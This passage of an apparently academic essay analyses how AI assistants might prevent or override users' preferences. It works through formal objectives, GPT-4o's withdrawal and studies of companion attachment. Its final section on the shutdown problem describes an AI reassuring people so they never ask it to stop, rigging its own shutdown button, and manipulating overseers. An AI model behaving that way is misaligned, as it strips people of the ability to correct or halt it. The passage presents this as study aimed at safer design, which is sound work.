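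Suppose he changes his mind anyway at the fifth step, perhaps after talking to his sister, and asks the assistant to stop. Complying would score −100 by the preferences he started with, and carrying on would score +100. So the assistant carries on, overriding his wish to be left alone, and by the sixth step he no longer has that wish.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term others have used for societies whose values stop changing. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the developers ask at a random step, there is a nine in ten chance that he will be a conspiracy theorist who wants more of the same.

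Lock-in isn't always bad. If Bob starts with his original views and briefly falls for a conspiracy theory, an assistant with the same objective declines his requests until he recovers, much as Odysseus's crew ignored his pleas. The objective preserves whichever views Bob held first, but whether we approve seems to depend on which views those are.

The paper's clearest case of an incentive to prevent a desire comes from a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. The player enjoys delivering onions to the pot or plates to the counter, and doing either job makes him like it more. Let *θ* be his taste for onions, from 0 to 1. Delivering an onion moves *θ* halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves it. Suppose he starts at 0, caring only about plates and the team's score. While crossing the kitchen, he notices that he could drop an onion into a pot on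 his way back. This would help the team but also raise *θ* to ½, and he might then start spending his time on onions. A robot that serves his initial preferences has an incentive to block him from delivering that first onion.

A robot that serves his real-time preferences has the opposite incentive. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a dish gives up to three points of enjoyment to someone who loves onions and one to someone who loves plates. The robot can gain by blocking the plates until he gives up and learns to like onions.

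### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Serving someone's initial preferences can also destroy those preferences. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it −10 at each step.

Suppose that ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at +10 and everything else at 0 (both numbers are invented), and that he spends nine of ten steps as a poet. Encouraging him then scores 90 under the initial objective and −90 under the real-time objective, while leaving him alone scores 0 under both. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will therefore push him into poetry, which satisfies his ambition but also removes it, and then keep him there, overriding his desire to stop.

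The final objective scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with, and it produces an odder policy. The assistant encourages Derek until the last step and then stops. His old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on his miserable years as a poet.

It is less obvious than in Bob's case that the assistant wrongs Derek by encouraging him. He knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway. If he wanted to be a poet however he came to feel about it, he had already accepted that he might be miserable. If he wanted it only on the assumption that he would go on wanting it, his ambition gives the assistant no reason to keep him writing once he no longer wants to. The model cannot directly express this difference, because its reward functions score actions and states but not changes from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as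 a limitation and suggest that future versions could let people score such changes explicitly.

### Eight objectives

The table sets out all eight objectives and what each implies for preventing and overriding desires.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Does it reward preventing desires? | Does it license overriding them? | Does it forbid useful help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Yes, if they would be hard to satisfy | Yes, if later scores make up for it | No, but it discourages help that makes people harder to please |
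| Final | Those the person ends up with | Yes, if they would lower the final score | Yes, because earlier objections don't count | No, but it also favours people who are easy to please |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Yes, if they would get in the way of the first ones | Yes, if they conflict with the first ones | Often, if the person didn't value it at the start |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had at that step under inaction | Seldom, because prevented desires still count | Yes, if the assistant caused them | Often, if its value depends on tastes the assistant would have to create |
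| Constrained | Current ones, but the assistant must leave their development unchanged | No, it rules this out | Yes, if later scores make up for it | Yes, including most teaching |
| Myopic | Current ones, for the present step only | No, but it can happen as a side effect | Not those about the present step | Yes, if the help is unwelcome now and pays off later |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Yes, if that set favours it | Yes, if they conflict with that set | Depends on the set |
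| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Only if no set loses by it | Only if no set does worse overall than under inaction | Often |

Several of these objectives resemble methods that developers already use. Recommender systems trained on engagement over long periods roughly follow the real-time objective. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgments of finished replies, which is closer to the final objective. This can reward chatbots for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A developer who learned a user's preferences once and then trained an assistant to satisfy them over long conversations would be using something like the initial objective. Such a therapy chatbot could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

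A system with the myopic objective ignores the future, so it can't plan to change anyone, but it can still change people by accident. Clickbait gets a good response at first and later leaves users disillusioned with the site, so a short-sighted recommender keeps serving it to anyone who still trusts the site. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon may let a system discover ways to make people addicted, which take more steps to work.

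The natural-shift objective handles prevention better than most. If Bob would have developed an interest in astronomy on his own, that interest still counts even if the assistant keeps it from forming, so the assistant gains little by preventing it. But desires that exist only because of the assistant don't count. Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so an assistant with this objective also sends him into poetry and disregards his pleas to stop. This seems wrong, since an assistant that has caused someone's misery has more reason than anyone to listen to him.

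### Why ParetoUD may permit only inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if it earns at least as much total reward as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. ParetoUD picks one of these policies that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another.

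In Bob's case this leaves only inaction. Over ten steps, original Bob gives inaction 100 points. A single conspiracy video would lower his total to 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, so he vetoes it. Converted Bob would welcome the video, but his approval can't cancel original Bob's veto.

Converted Bob has a veto too, even if he never exists. Suppose the assistant could also teach Bob to check sources, which original Bob scores at +20 a step and converted Bob scores at −150. Original Bob prefers the lessons to inaction, but converted Bob prefers inaction, which he scores at −100. ParetoUD therefore forbids the lessons because converted Bob would object, even though Bob would become him only if the assistant showed him the videos. This problem gets worse as assistants get more persuasive, because the more ways an assistant could change someone, the more possible selves could object to what it does for the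 person as they are now.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and asks for a video, doing nothing means refusing him, which he scores at −100. ParetoUD still requires the refusal because original Bob objects to the video. A rule intended to avoid harming any of a person's selves can therefore override what the person wants now.

ParetoUD can also allow influence that looks wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self scores this at 0, compared with −1 before, but the frightened man he becomes scores it at −5 because of his anxiety and missed target. ParetoUD permits the scare because each possible version of the man would rather drink two units than one, and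 none of them gets to compare being anxious with being calm.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems sensible for a site whose only product is conspiracy videos, but much less so for a tutor, whose purpose is to change what pupils know and care about.

### Education and manipulation can have the same numbers

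Carroll and colleagues argue that no objective based only on the formal structure, whether one of the eight or a new one, could be right in every case. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's.

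Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let a video site convert Bob. If they are right, any objective that depends only on the scores and transitions must go wrong in one of the two cases, because those are the same in both. Not everyone will agree about Diana, who may have good reason to want an evening off, but other pairs are easy to construct. The same scores and transitions might also describe both a teacher who gets a bored pupil to love algebra and a recruiter who gets a lonely student to love a sect.

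One objection is that the tables leave out relevant facts, such as whether anyone lied. The site may have lied to Bob, while the trainer presumably didn't lie to Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that developers could include everything relevant or get people to express it as scores. These difficulties make the problem hard in practice, but more information could still help. The most promising information to add is how the preferences changed.

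Legitimate preference change could therefore serve as a design standard. The assistant would have to avoid changing Bob by illegitimate means, such as deception or exploiting a compulsion, but it wouldn't have to decide whether the original or converted Bob was the real one. The earlier cases suggest several possible tests of legitimacy, such as whether the change engaged the person's own reasoning, as Betty's advice about tea did, or whether it would last if the person found out about it. A developer can apply these tests without knowing how the person's life will turn out.

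Standards that assess how a preference changes work best on persuasion, where there is an argument or a trick to examine. An assistant can prevent a desire without arguing, lying or putting pressure on anyone, for example by never mentioning music to someone who would have loved the cello. A standard that looks only at what an assistant does to people's existing preferences would miss this. To catch it, the standard would also have to cover what the assistant leaves out, and perhaps require it to offer a reasonable range of things the user hasn't asked for. The standard doesn't help much with overriding either. An assistant that refuses to order a burger Alice wants may not change her preferences at all, so there is no process of change to assess, and we need some other reason to say that the refusal is right or wrong.

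### Limits on how far an assistant may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) turn the idea of legitimate change into a set of mathematical constraints. They think assistants inevitably influence what people want, and they criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test and ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in practice. Their assistant tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits.

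- Inner coherence limits the total conflict it may cause between someone's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be, looking back from the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far their preferences may move from a baseline, which is how they would have developed under some reference policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences don't, on average, increase.
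- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the assistant to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

The original model combines beliefs and preferences in *θ*, but this one tracks the person's beliefs separately, along with how the system presents information, which is enough to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy videos make Bob's beliefs less accurate, they violate the epistemic limit, while a trainer who tells Diana the truth about exercise stays within it. The limit wouldn't help with a site that gave Maya a taste for celebrity feuds, because she could acquire that taste without her beliefs becoming less accurate.

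Bounded influence applies directly to prevention. Suppose a girl's interest in chess, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have grown by 0.1 a week for five weeks under the baseline, but her assistant keeps it at 0. The weekly gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. If the limit on the total is 1, the assistant breaks it in the fifth week, although the girl has noticed nothing and has no complaint. If it instead let her become interested and then refused to play, her interest might stay exactly as it was, and the refusal would use up none of the allowance. This limit therefore restrains preventing more than overriding. (It compares average preferences, so it could also miss a system that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two extremes.)

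Some of the other limits could encourage an assistant to prevent desires from forming. Suppose a man who has always seen himself as the heir to his family's farm is about to discover that he wants to be a nurse. The new desire would put his goals in serious conflict with his identity. An assistant with a strict limit on inner conflict could stay within it by making sure he never hears about nursing, so that limit is safe only if the assistant's influence is also tightly limited. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as any test based on later approval, because converted Bob would approve of his own conversion.

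Empowerment may be the most useful of the five for someone like Derek. An assistant that didn't know whether he would like being a poet could help him write at weekends before he gave up his job. This would let new preferences form and leave him able to act on them.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal depends on the baseline and the size of the limits, and they leave both open. They suggest comparing an educational assistant's influence with a human tutor's instead of with no teaching at all. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable if someone's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. Measured against what would have happened without help, for example, a literacy programme exerts a great deal of influence on the village women who had never thought of learning to read, while keeping them away from books exerts none. Choosing a better baseline means deciding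 what the women should have had the chance to want, which can't be settled mathematically.

### Assistants that keep up with their users

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that an assistant faithful to someone's present values may hold them back by preventing the experiences through which people grow. Their evidence is a mathematical model and simulations, not data on people.

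In the model, each person's values are a point in space, and so are the values that would serve them best in their social environment, which slowly change. People learn from their surroundings at a rate *w*. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, updates it at a rate *λ*, and pulls the user towards it with strength *α*. If the environment moves at a steady speed *v*, the user trails behind it by a distance of

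(*α* + *λ*) × *v* ÷ (*λ* × *w*).

With the default settings from the paper's simulations (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05, *v* = 0.002), this distance is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull it would be 0.04, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the pull is five times as strong, the lag is 0.24. But the distance between the user and the assistant's estimate is *v* ÷ *λ*, or 0.02, in every case. The assistant therefore seems equally accurate to the user however much it increases her lag, so she has no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

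Strictly, the assistant in these equations delays change rather than preventing it. After a single change in the environment, the user always catches up eventually. But a delay can have the same effect as prevention if an opportunity doesn't last. For example, someone who becomes interested in a scholarship two years after the deadline can no longer apply for it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive value model as a remedy. When the user has fallen behind, the assistant weakens its pull and updates its estimate faster. It needs to do both, because if it only weakened its pull, it would keep its old estimate and pull her back later. Faster updating alone also helps. Raising *λ* from 0.1 to 0.5 at the default pull reduces the lag from 0.08 to 0.048. An assistant can't directly observe how far someone is from the values that would suit them best, so it would have to rely on indirect signs.

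The case against anchoring is weaker than it appears from these figures, because the model assumes that the environment always changes for the better. If a society is turning against a minority, an assistant that slows its users' adjustment to the new norms benefits them and others. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish harmful change from useful change, and that anchoring may sometimes protect people.

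Fast updating also doesn't help Bob. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist on Monday, an assistant that revises its estimate overnight will recommend conspiracy videos on Tuesday, whether a friend or the assistant itself persuaded him. An assistant could perhaps update quickly when a change comes from the rest of someone's life, and slowly when its own recommendations probably caused the change. If Bob took up astronomy because of a friend, he would get help with it straight away, but an interest that began with the assistant's own videos would have to last for a while without further encouragement before the assistant served it.

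## AI companions: discouraging attachment and withdrawing a model people love

People sometimes come to want the assistant itself. AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. General-purpose assistants can fill the same role, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did for many people. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days from May 2024. OpenAI later withdrew it from users who loved it, overriding a desire they already held. The company also trained newer models to discourage such attachments, partly to prevent the desire from forming.

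### Two withdrawals

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. During the launch, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours, thousands of users were posting petitions and testimonials, many with the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. According to The Decoder, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults.

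On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February. It said it had restored the model after the first withdrawal because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth, and that users could now adjust warmth and enthusiasm in newer models. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder notes that this could be hundreds of thousands of people, and reports that more than 20,000 had signed petitions. Some users told TechRadar that the retirement felt like a broken promise (*I'm losing one of the most important people in my life*). Altman didn't mention the retirement directly on a podcast in early February, but Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

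The 0.1% figure partly reflects the earlier change of default. Most people who joined ChatGPT after August met GPT-5 first and had little chance to become attached to GPT-4o. Six months of prevention shrank the group whose desires OpenAI would override in February, and the company then cited its small size as a reason to go ahead. This isn't necessarily objectionable, since a generational tobacco ban also works by letting the number of users dwindle. But people who missed GPT-4o had much more influence on the decision than newcomers who would have loved it. They got the model back for six months, while the newcomers had no reason to protest because they had nothing to miss.

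### What users said they had lost

Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for things like work. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Wu collected a larger set of 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 36.7% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 30.6% how GPT-4o talked, 29.3% users' rights and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could give two reasons. Both collections consist of posts from campaigners, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among other users.

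Adjustable warmth didn't satisfy everyone. A newer model can satisfy someone who wants warm conversation, but not someone who wants Rui and thinks that only GPT-4o can be Rui, however pleasant the replacement is.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or ended a companion service, and analysed Reddit posts surrounding 19 of them for signs of distress. After an average disruption, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, though the result for suicidal thoughts is also consistent with no change. Stress then eased over the following two weeks. The immediate effects were worse when a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model, than when it only made the service less convenient or lowered its quality.

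These figures describe the language used in online communities, not diagnoses. Do and colleagues also required a documented backlash for most of the cases they included, so a typical product change probably causes less distress.

### Making attachment less likely

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes rules meant to discourage attachment. They distinguish healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened attachment. After it retrained GPT-5, the share of replies that broke the rules fell by about 80% in real use. In an automated test on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the new version scored 97% compliance and the previous one 50%. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired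 replies from the new version than from GPT-4o, although across OpenAI's mental health topics they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Apart from the estimate of 0.15%, these figures grade what the model writes. None of them shows that fewer people became attached.

In OpenAI's sample exchange, a user writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations easier. Since the user already has the preference, the reply can only try to weaken it, not prevent it, and it does so openly. Prevention happens earlier, through how warmly a model talks to people who aren't yet attached.

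There is good experimental evidence that repeated conversations with a warm AI can increase people's desire for AI companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased people's sadness when conversations ended by 6.0 points out of 100 and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. In a separate trial, people who had only one conversation showed no detectable change in that intention a month later.

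Enjoyment moved in the opposite direction. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer can therefore prevent some people from starting to want a companion by making its model less warm, without refusing anyone a conversation.

### Closing open-ended chat to under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide, and under heavy legal and regulatory pressure, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), notes that California has passed the first chatbot safety regulations in the United States.

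Suppose Ana is 13 and has never used Character.AI, while Ben is 16 and has talked to the same character every evening for a year. The restriction keeps Ana from forming an attachment there until she is 18. Ben already has one, and he has to wait two years or find another service. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think the restriction was much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

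| Measure | Effect on a newcomer | Effect on someone already attached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 becomes the default | Makes attachment to GPT-4o unlikely | Frustrates the desire until OpenAI restores GPT-4o |
| Rules on emotional reliance | Make attachment less likely | Try to weaken the desire, but leave the chatbot available |
| Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Prevents attachment to GPT-4o there | Frustrates the desire, with no planned end |
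| End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Prevents attachment there until 18 | Frustrates the desire until 18 |

Generational tobacco bans exempt existing smokers, largely because they already depend on the product. A similar exemption would let Ben keep his companion. But the restriction is meant to protect young people from intense use, and Ben is in more immediate danger of that than Ana. Exempting existing users would leave out the people who most urgently need protection. The safety case for overriding Ben's desire may therefore be stronger than the case for preventing Ana's, even though he loses more.

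A company would better recognise the difference by closing the service to newcomers at once and ending it gradually for existing users, with a chance to save their conversations and someone to talk to. The two-hour limit was a small step towards this. Do and colleagues found no clear evidence that changes affecting vulnerable groups caused larger rises in distress, but few of their cases involved such groups, and forum posts can't show how a particular teenager is coping.

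### What a company owes people whose attachment it encouraged

Lai argues that companies that deliberately cultivate companion-like personas take on long-term obligations, and can't treat retiring a model as a purely technical matter. Parfit's drug example helps show why. Suppose Parfit injects you with an addictive drug, promises a lifetime supply, and stops the deliveries after a year. He owes you something he doesn't owe a neighbour he never injected, because he caused your craving and promised to keep supplying the drug. Your claim also depends on how bad it is to go without.

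OpenAI fits this comparison only partly. It supplied a warm model for well over a year, but there's little evidence that it meant to make people dependent. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company reversed it within days. The New York Times reports that OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it began a project with MIT researchers. That looks more like carelessness than design, but people can still owe something for harm they cause carelessly. Altman's promise is probably a firmer basis for a claim, though it covers only paying adults.

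Such an obligation needn't require the company to keep the model running forever. A doctor who has carelessly made a patient dependent on sedatives should help the patient come off them safely, rather than cut off the supply overnight or renew the prescription for life. A study by Do and colleagues offers some evidence that similar help matters for companions. When companies provided no practical support, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version, the immediate rise in the odds of lonely posts was 49.2% larger than when they did. Only 8 of the 30 disruptions came with any such support.

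Advance notice did not clearly affect initial distress, but language suggesting depression increased more over the next two weeks when notice was poor. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before a conversation ended reduced people's feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached.

By these standards, OpenAI handled the February withdrawal of GPT-4o better than the August one, since it gave two weeks' notice and had built alternatives. But it let business and education customers keep the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than people who were losing a companion. If OpenAI could run the model for those customers, it is hard to see why it couldn't have given attached users the same extra seven weeks.

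It seems mostly true that a company could escape these obligations by preventing users from getting attached, since someone who never hands out an addictive drug has no addicts to look after. But this gives companies a self-interested reason to make chatbots colder, whether or not that is good for users.

### Whether telling users makes a difference

Discouraging attachment is easier to justify when users know about it, and telling them has little downside for the developer. A cooler tone can still keep people from becoming attached when they know its purpose, whereas some influences stop working once people discover them. Disclosure also lets people who dislike the policy change the settings or go elsewhere. Newcomers need disclosure most, because existing users can compare the new tone with the old one.

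A statement on a company's website may not be enough to warn users that their model can change. Wu describes how, in September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Later that month, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that this could happen in the middle of a chat. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o to talk about a bereavement might suddenly get replies from another model. A notice in the chat would help her far more than an announcement she might not have seen.

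Even a clear notice doesn't give people a choice. In Lai's collection, 31 posts used strongly coercive terms for the August change, such as "forced" or "imposed", and 51.6% of these also appealed to rights or fair process. Among posts with milder language or no mention of lost choice, the figure was about 15%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some users objected to having no say as well as to losing the model. OpenAI's warmth controls address that complaint better than an explanation would, because users can choose a cooler style to avoid getting attached or a warmer one if they prefer it.

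### What lonely people might lose

A chatbot designed to prevent attachment may also deny lonely people something they would have valued. There is some evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than just before. Their average loneliness score fell by about 7.6 points from 36.6. They had also underestimated how much it would help, so people who have never tried a companion may not realize how much they would benefit.

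Longer trials find little lasting effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups didn't differ significantly in social health. Kirk and colleagues likewise detected no difference in social or emotional health between people who used the warm versions for four weeks and people who used the cold ones.

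UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial comparing a chatbot with human company. Each day for two weeks, 296 first-term university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the diary did, but it was no better at reducing loneliness.

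Chatbots may also take the place of other people. In an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users, reported in Kraut and Yang's *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for a day, and the difference remained two weeks after they started again. Many had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from the AI. Participants had mostly used AI for practical tasks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that using it for companionship predicted lower well-being, but people whose lives are getting worse may also turn to companions more. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

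Most people, then, probably wouldn't miss out on a lasting cure for loneliness by using a cooler chatbot. But satisfying a desire can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce loneliness. On the proactive view, coming to want a companion and having one can be a benefit in itself, although on Heathwood's theory this requires genuine attraction, not just compulsion. Kirk and colleagues found both patterns. Over the month, 45.2% of participants came to like their AI more and to feel sadder at parting from it, while 23.0% liked it less but felt sadder at parting, which is closer to Parfit's joyless addict. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the second pattern. A cooler design could spare that person a dependency, but it could also deprive others of a companion they would have kept enjoying.

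The trials are least informative about the people with the most to lose. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the student study, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might be more valuable to isolated groups such as elderly adults. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials on loneliness, with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a serious harm. An eighty-year-old who would otherwise talk to nobody might lose a great deal from a design that suits a student in a busy hall of residence. Letting adults choose how warm their chatbot is would allow for this difference, though people choosing for the first time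 may not foresee how much they will come to want its company.

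## An AI that obeys a shutdown request but discourages people from making it

Companies that withdraw an AI companion act against people's desire to keep it running. People can also want an AI to stop, and the AI itself may then have a reason to obstruct them. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) imagine a highly capable chatbot whose objective is to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. If she asks to end the conversation, it could override her desire to stop by opening a new window and continuing. It could also steer the conversation so that she never wants to stop.

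A rule that the chatbot must comply with every request forbids it from ignoring requests but not from discouraging them. The rule may even make discouragement more likely, because an AI that can ignore requests has no need to discourage them. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that penalising an AI for refusing requests gives it a reason to keep people from sending any, while rewarding it for accepting requests gives it a reason to provoke them.

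### Five conditions

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable AI that people can reliably turn off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study it with a simple model in which the AI acts, people then press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts once more. They look for an objective that meets five conditions:

- The AI has reason to shut down if people press the button.
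- It has no reason to prevent them from pressing it.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or get others to press it.
- It builds other AI systems only if those also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The first condition concerns obeying a shutdown request, and the second covers two things an AI might do before any request reaches it. The AI could lock the door on someone who is coming to press the shutdown button, which overrides her desire to press it. It could also convince her that she doesn't need to come. That prevents or removes the desire, and she may never know there was anything to object to.

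### When reassurance pays

Suppose an AI always obeys shutdown requests. Its objective gives a score of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it stops. There is a 50% chance that people will ask it to stop. It can reassure them, which lowers its score by 1 but ensures that they won't ask.

If the AI leaves people alone, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it reassures them, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. So it reassures them, nobody asks it to stop, and it never disobeys a request. This is an influence incentive like those of the assistants that served Bob and Derek, except that here the desire is to stop the AI.

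More generally, the AI gains by reassuring people whenever what it gives up to do so is less than the chance of a shutdown request multiplied by the difference in value between continuing and stopping. Here that product is 5. If the chance of a request were only 5%, the product would be 0.5 and the AI would not reassure people. The AI therefore has the most reason to reassure people when they are most likely to request a shutdown.

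An obvious remedy is to make stopping worth 10 as well. The table adds a third option, in which the AI gives up 0.1 to tell people about a fault, which raises the chance of a shutdown request to 90%.

| What the AI does | Expected score if stopping is worth 0 | Expected score if stopping is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 5 | 10 |
| Reassures them | 9 | 9 |
| Tells them about the fault | 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |

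The AI no longer has an incentive to reassure people, since doing so would lower its utility by 1 and gain it nothing. But it has no incentive to mention the fault either. Even if telling people didn't lower its utility, the AI would be indifferent between telling them and keeping quiet.

The two outcomes don't have to be worth exactly the same. In this example, the AI no longer gains by reassuring people once stopping is worth 8. If it could also make people certain to ask by alarming them, at a loss of 1, it would gain by doing so when stopping was worth more than 12. Between 8 and 12, it does neither. However, if each kind of influence reduced the value to the AI by only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.2. Soares and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Developers would therefore need to set the values more precisely for an AI that was better at influencing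 people. Soares and colleagues also warn that setting the value of stopping too high is dangerous, because an AI that couldn't reach its own shutdown button might do harm on purpose to get people to press it.

### What an indifferent AI still has reason to do

The value an AI expects from continuing changes as it works, so a fixed value for shutting down would soon be too high or too low. Utility indifference, a technique that the researcher Stuart Armstrong developed, keeps adjusting that value. If people press the shutdown button, the AI receives whatever it would have expected to get if they hadn't. Soares and colleagues prove that until such an AI learns whether people have pressed the button, it acts exactly as if they never will.

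An AI that plans as though no shutdown command will come causes trouble when it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey such a command.

An AI that is compensated for being shut down can still have a reason to influence shutdown requests. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. But if it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button always means heads. This raises both its compensation for being shut down and its expected score to 10.

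The same reasoning can apply to people's wishes. Suppose people would ask the AI to stop whenever the coin landed heads, because they dislike what it would do next. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed tails, so the AI expects a score of 0. If it could persuade them not to mind, its expected score would return to 5. An indifferent AI can therefore gain from changing what people object to, though not just from making requests rarer. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially disastrous, since people may object most strongly to the outcomes that a faulty objective scores highest.

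An AI may also discourage shutdown requests by accident. In one of Carey and Everitt's models, manipulating people raises the AI's score on its ordinary task but also leads some of them not to ask for a shutdown they would have preferred. An indifferent AI manipulates them anyway. It obeys every request it receives, but people end up worse off on average than if it had shut down.

Hudson instead proposes that developers let the AI refuse requests without penalty, then score each action as though it had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1 in the first example, leaving people alone and complying scores 10.1, while reassuring them and complying scores 9.1. The AI therefore leaves people alone and complies, and according to Hudson it performs its ordinary task as well as before. Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't discourage the AI from preventing requests in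 ways that don't lower its score. This seems a serious gap for reassurance, because a chatbot may be able to use a soothing tone without lowering its score. Any reason to keep people informed would also have to come from the AI's original goal.

### Thornley's three theorems

The example assumes that the AI cares whether it continues. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that it would be difficult to build a useful AI that doesn't care.

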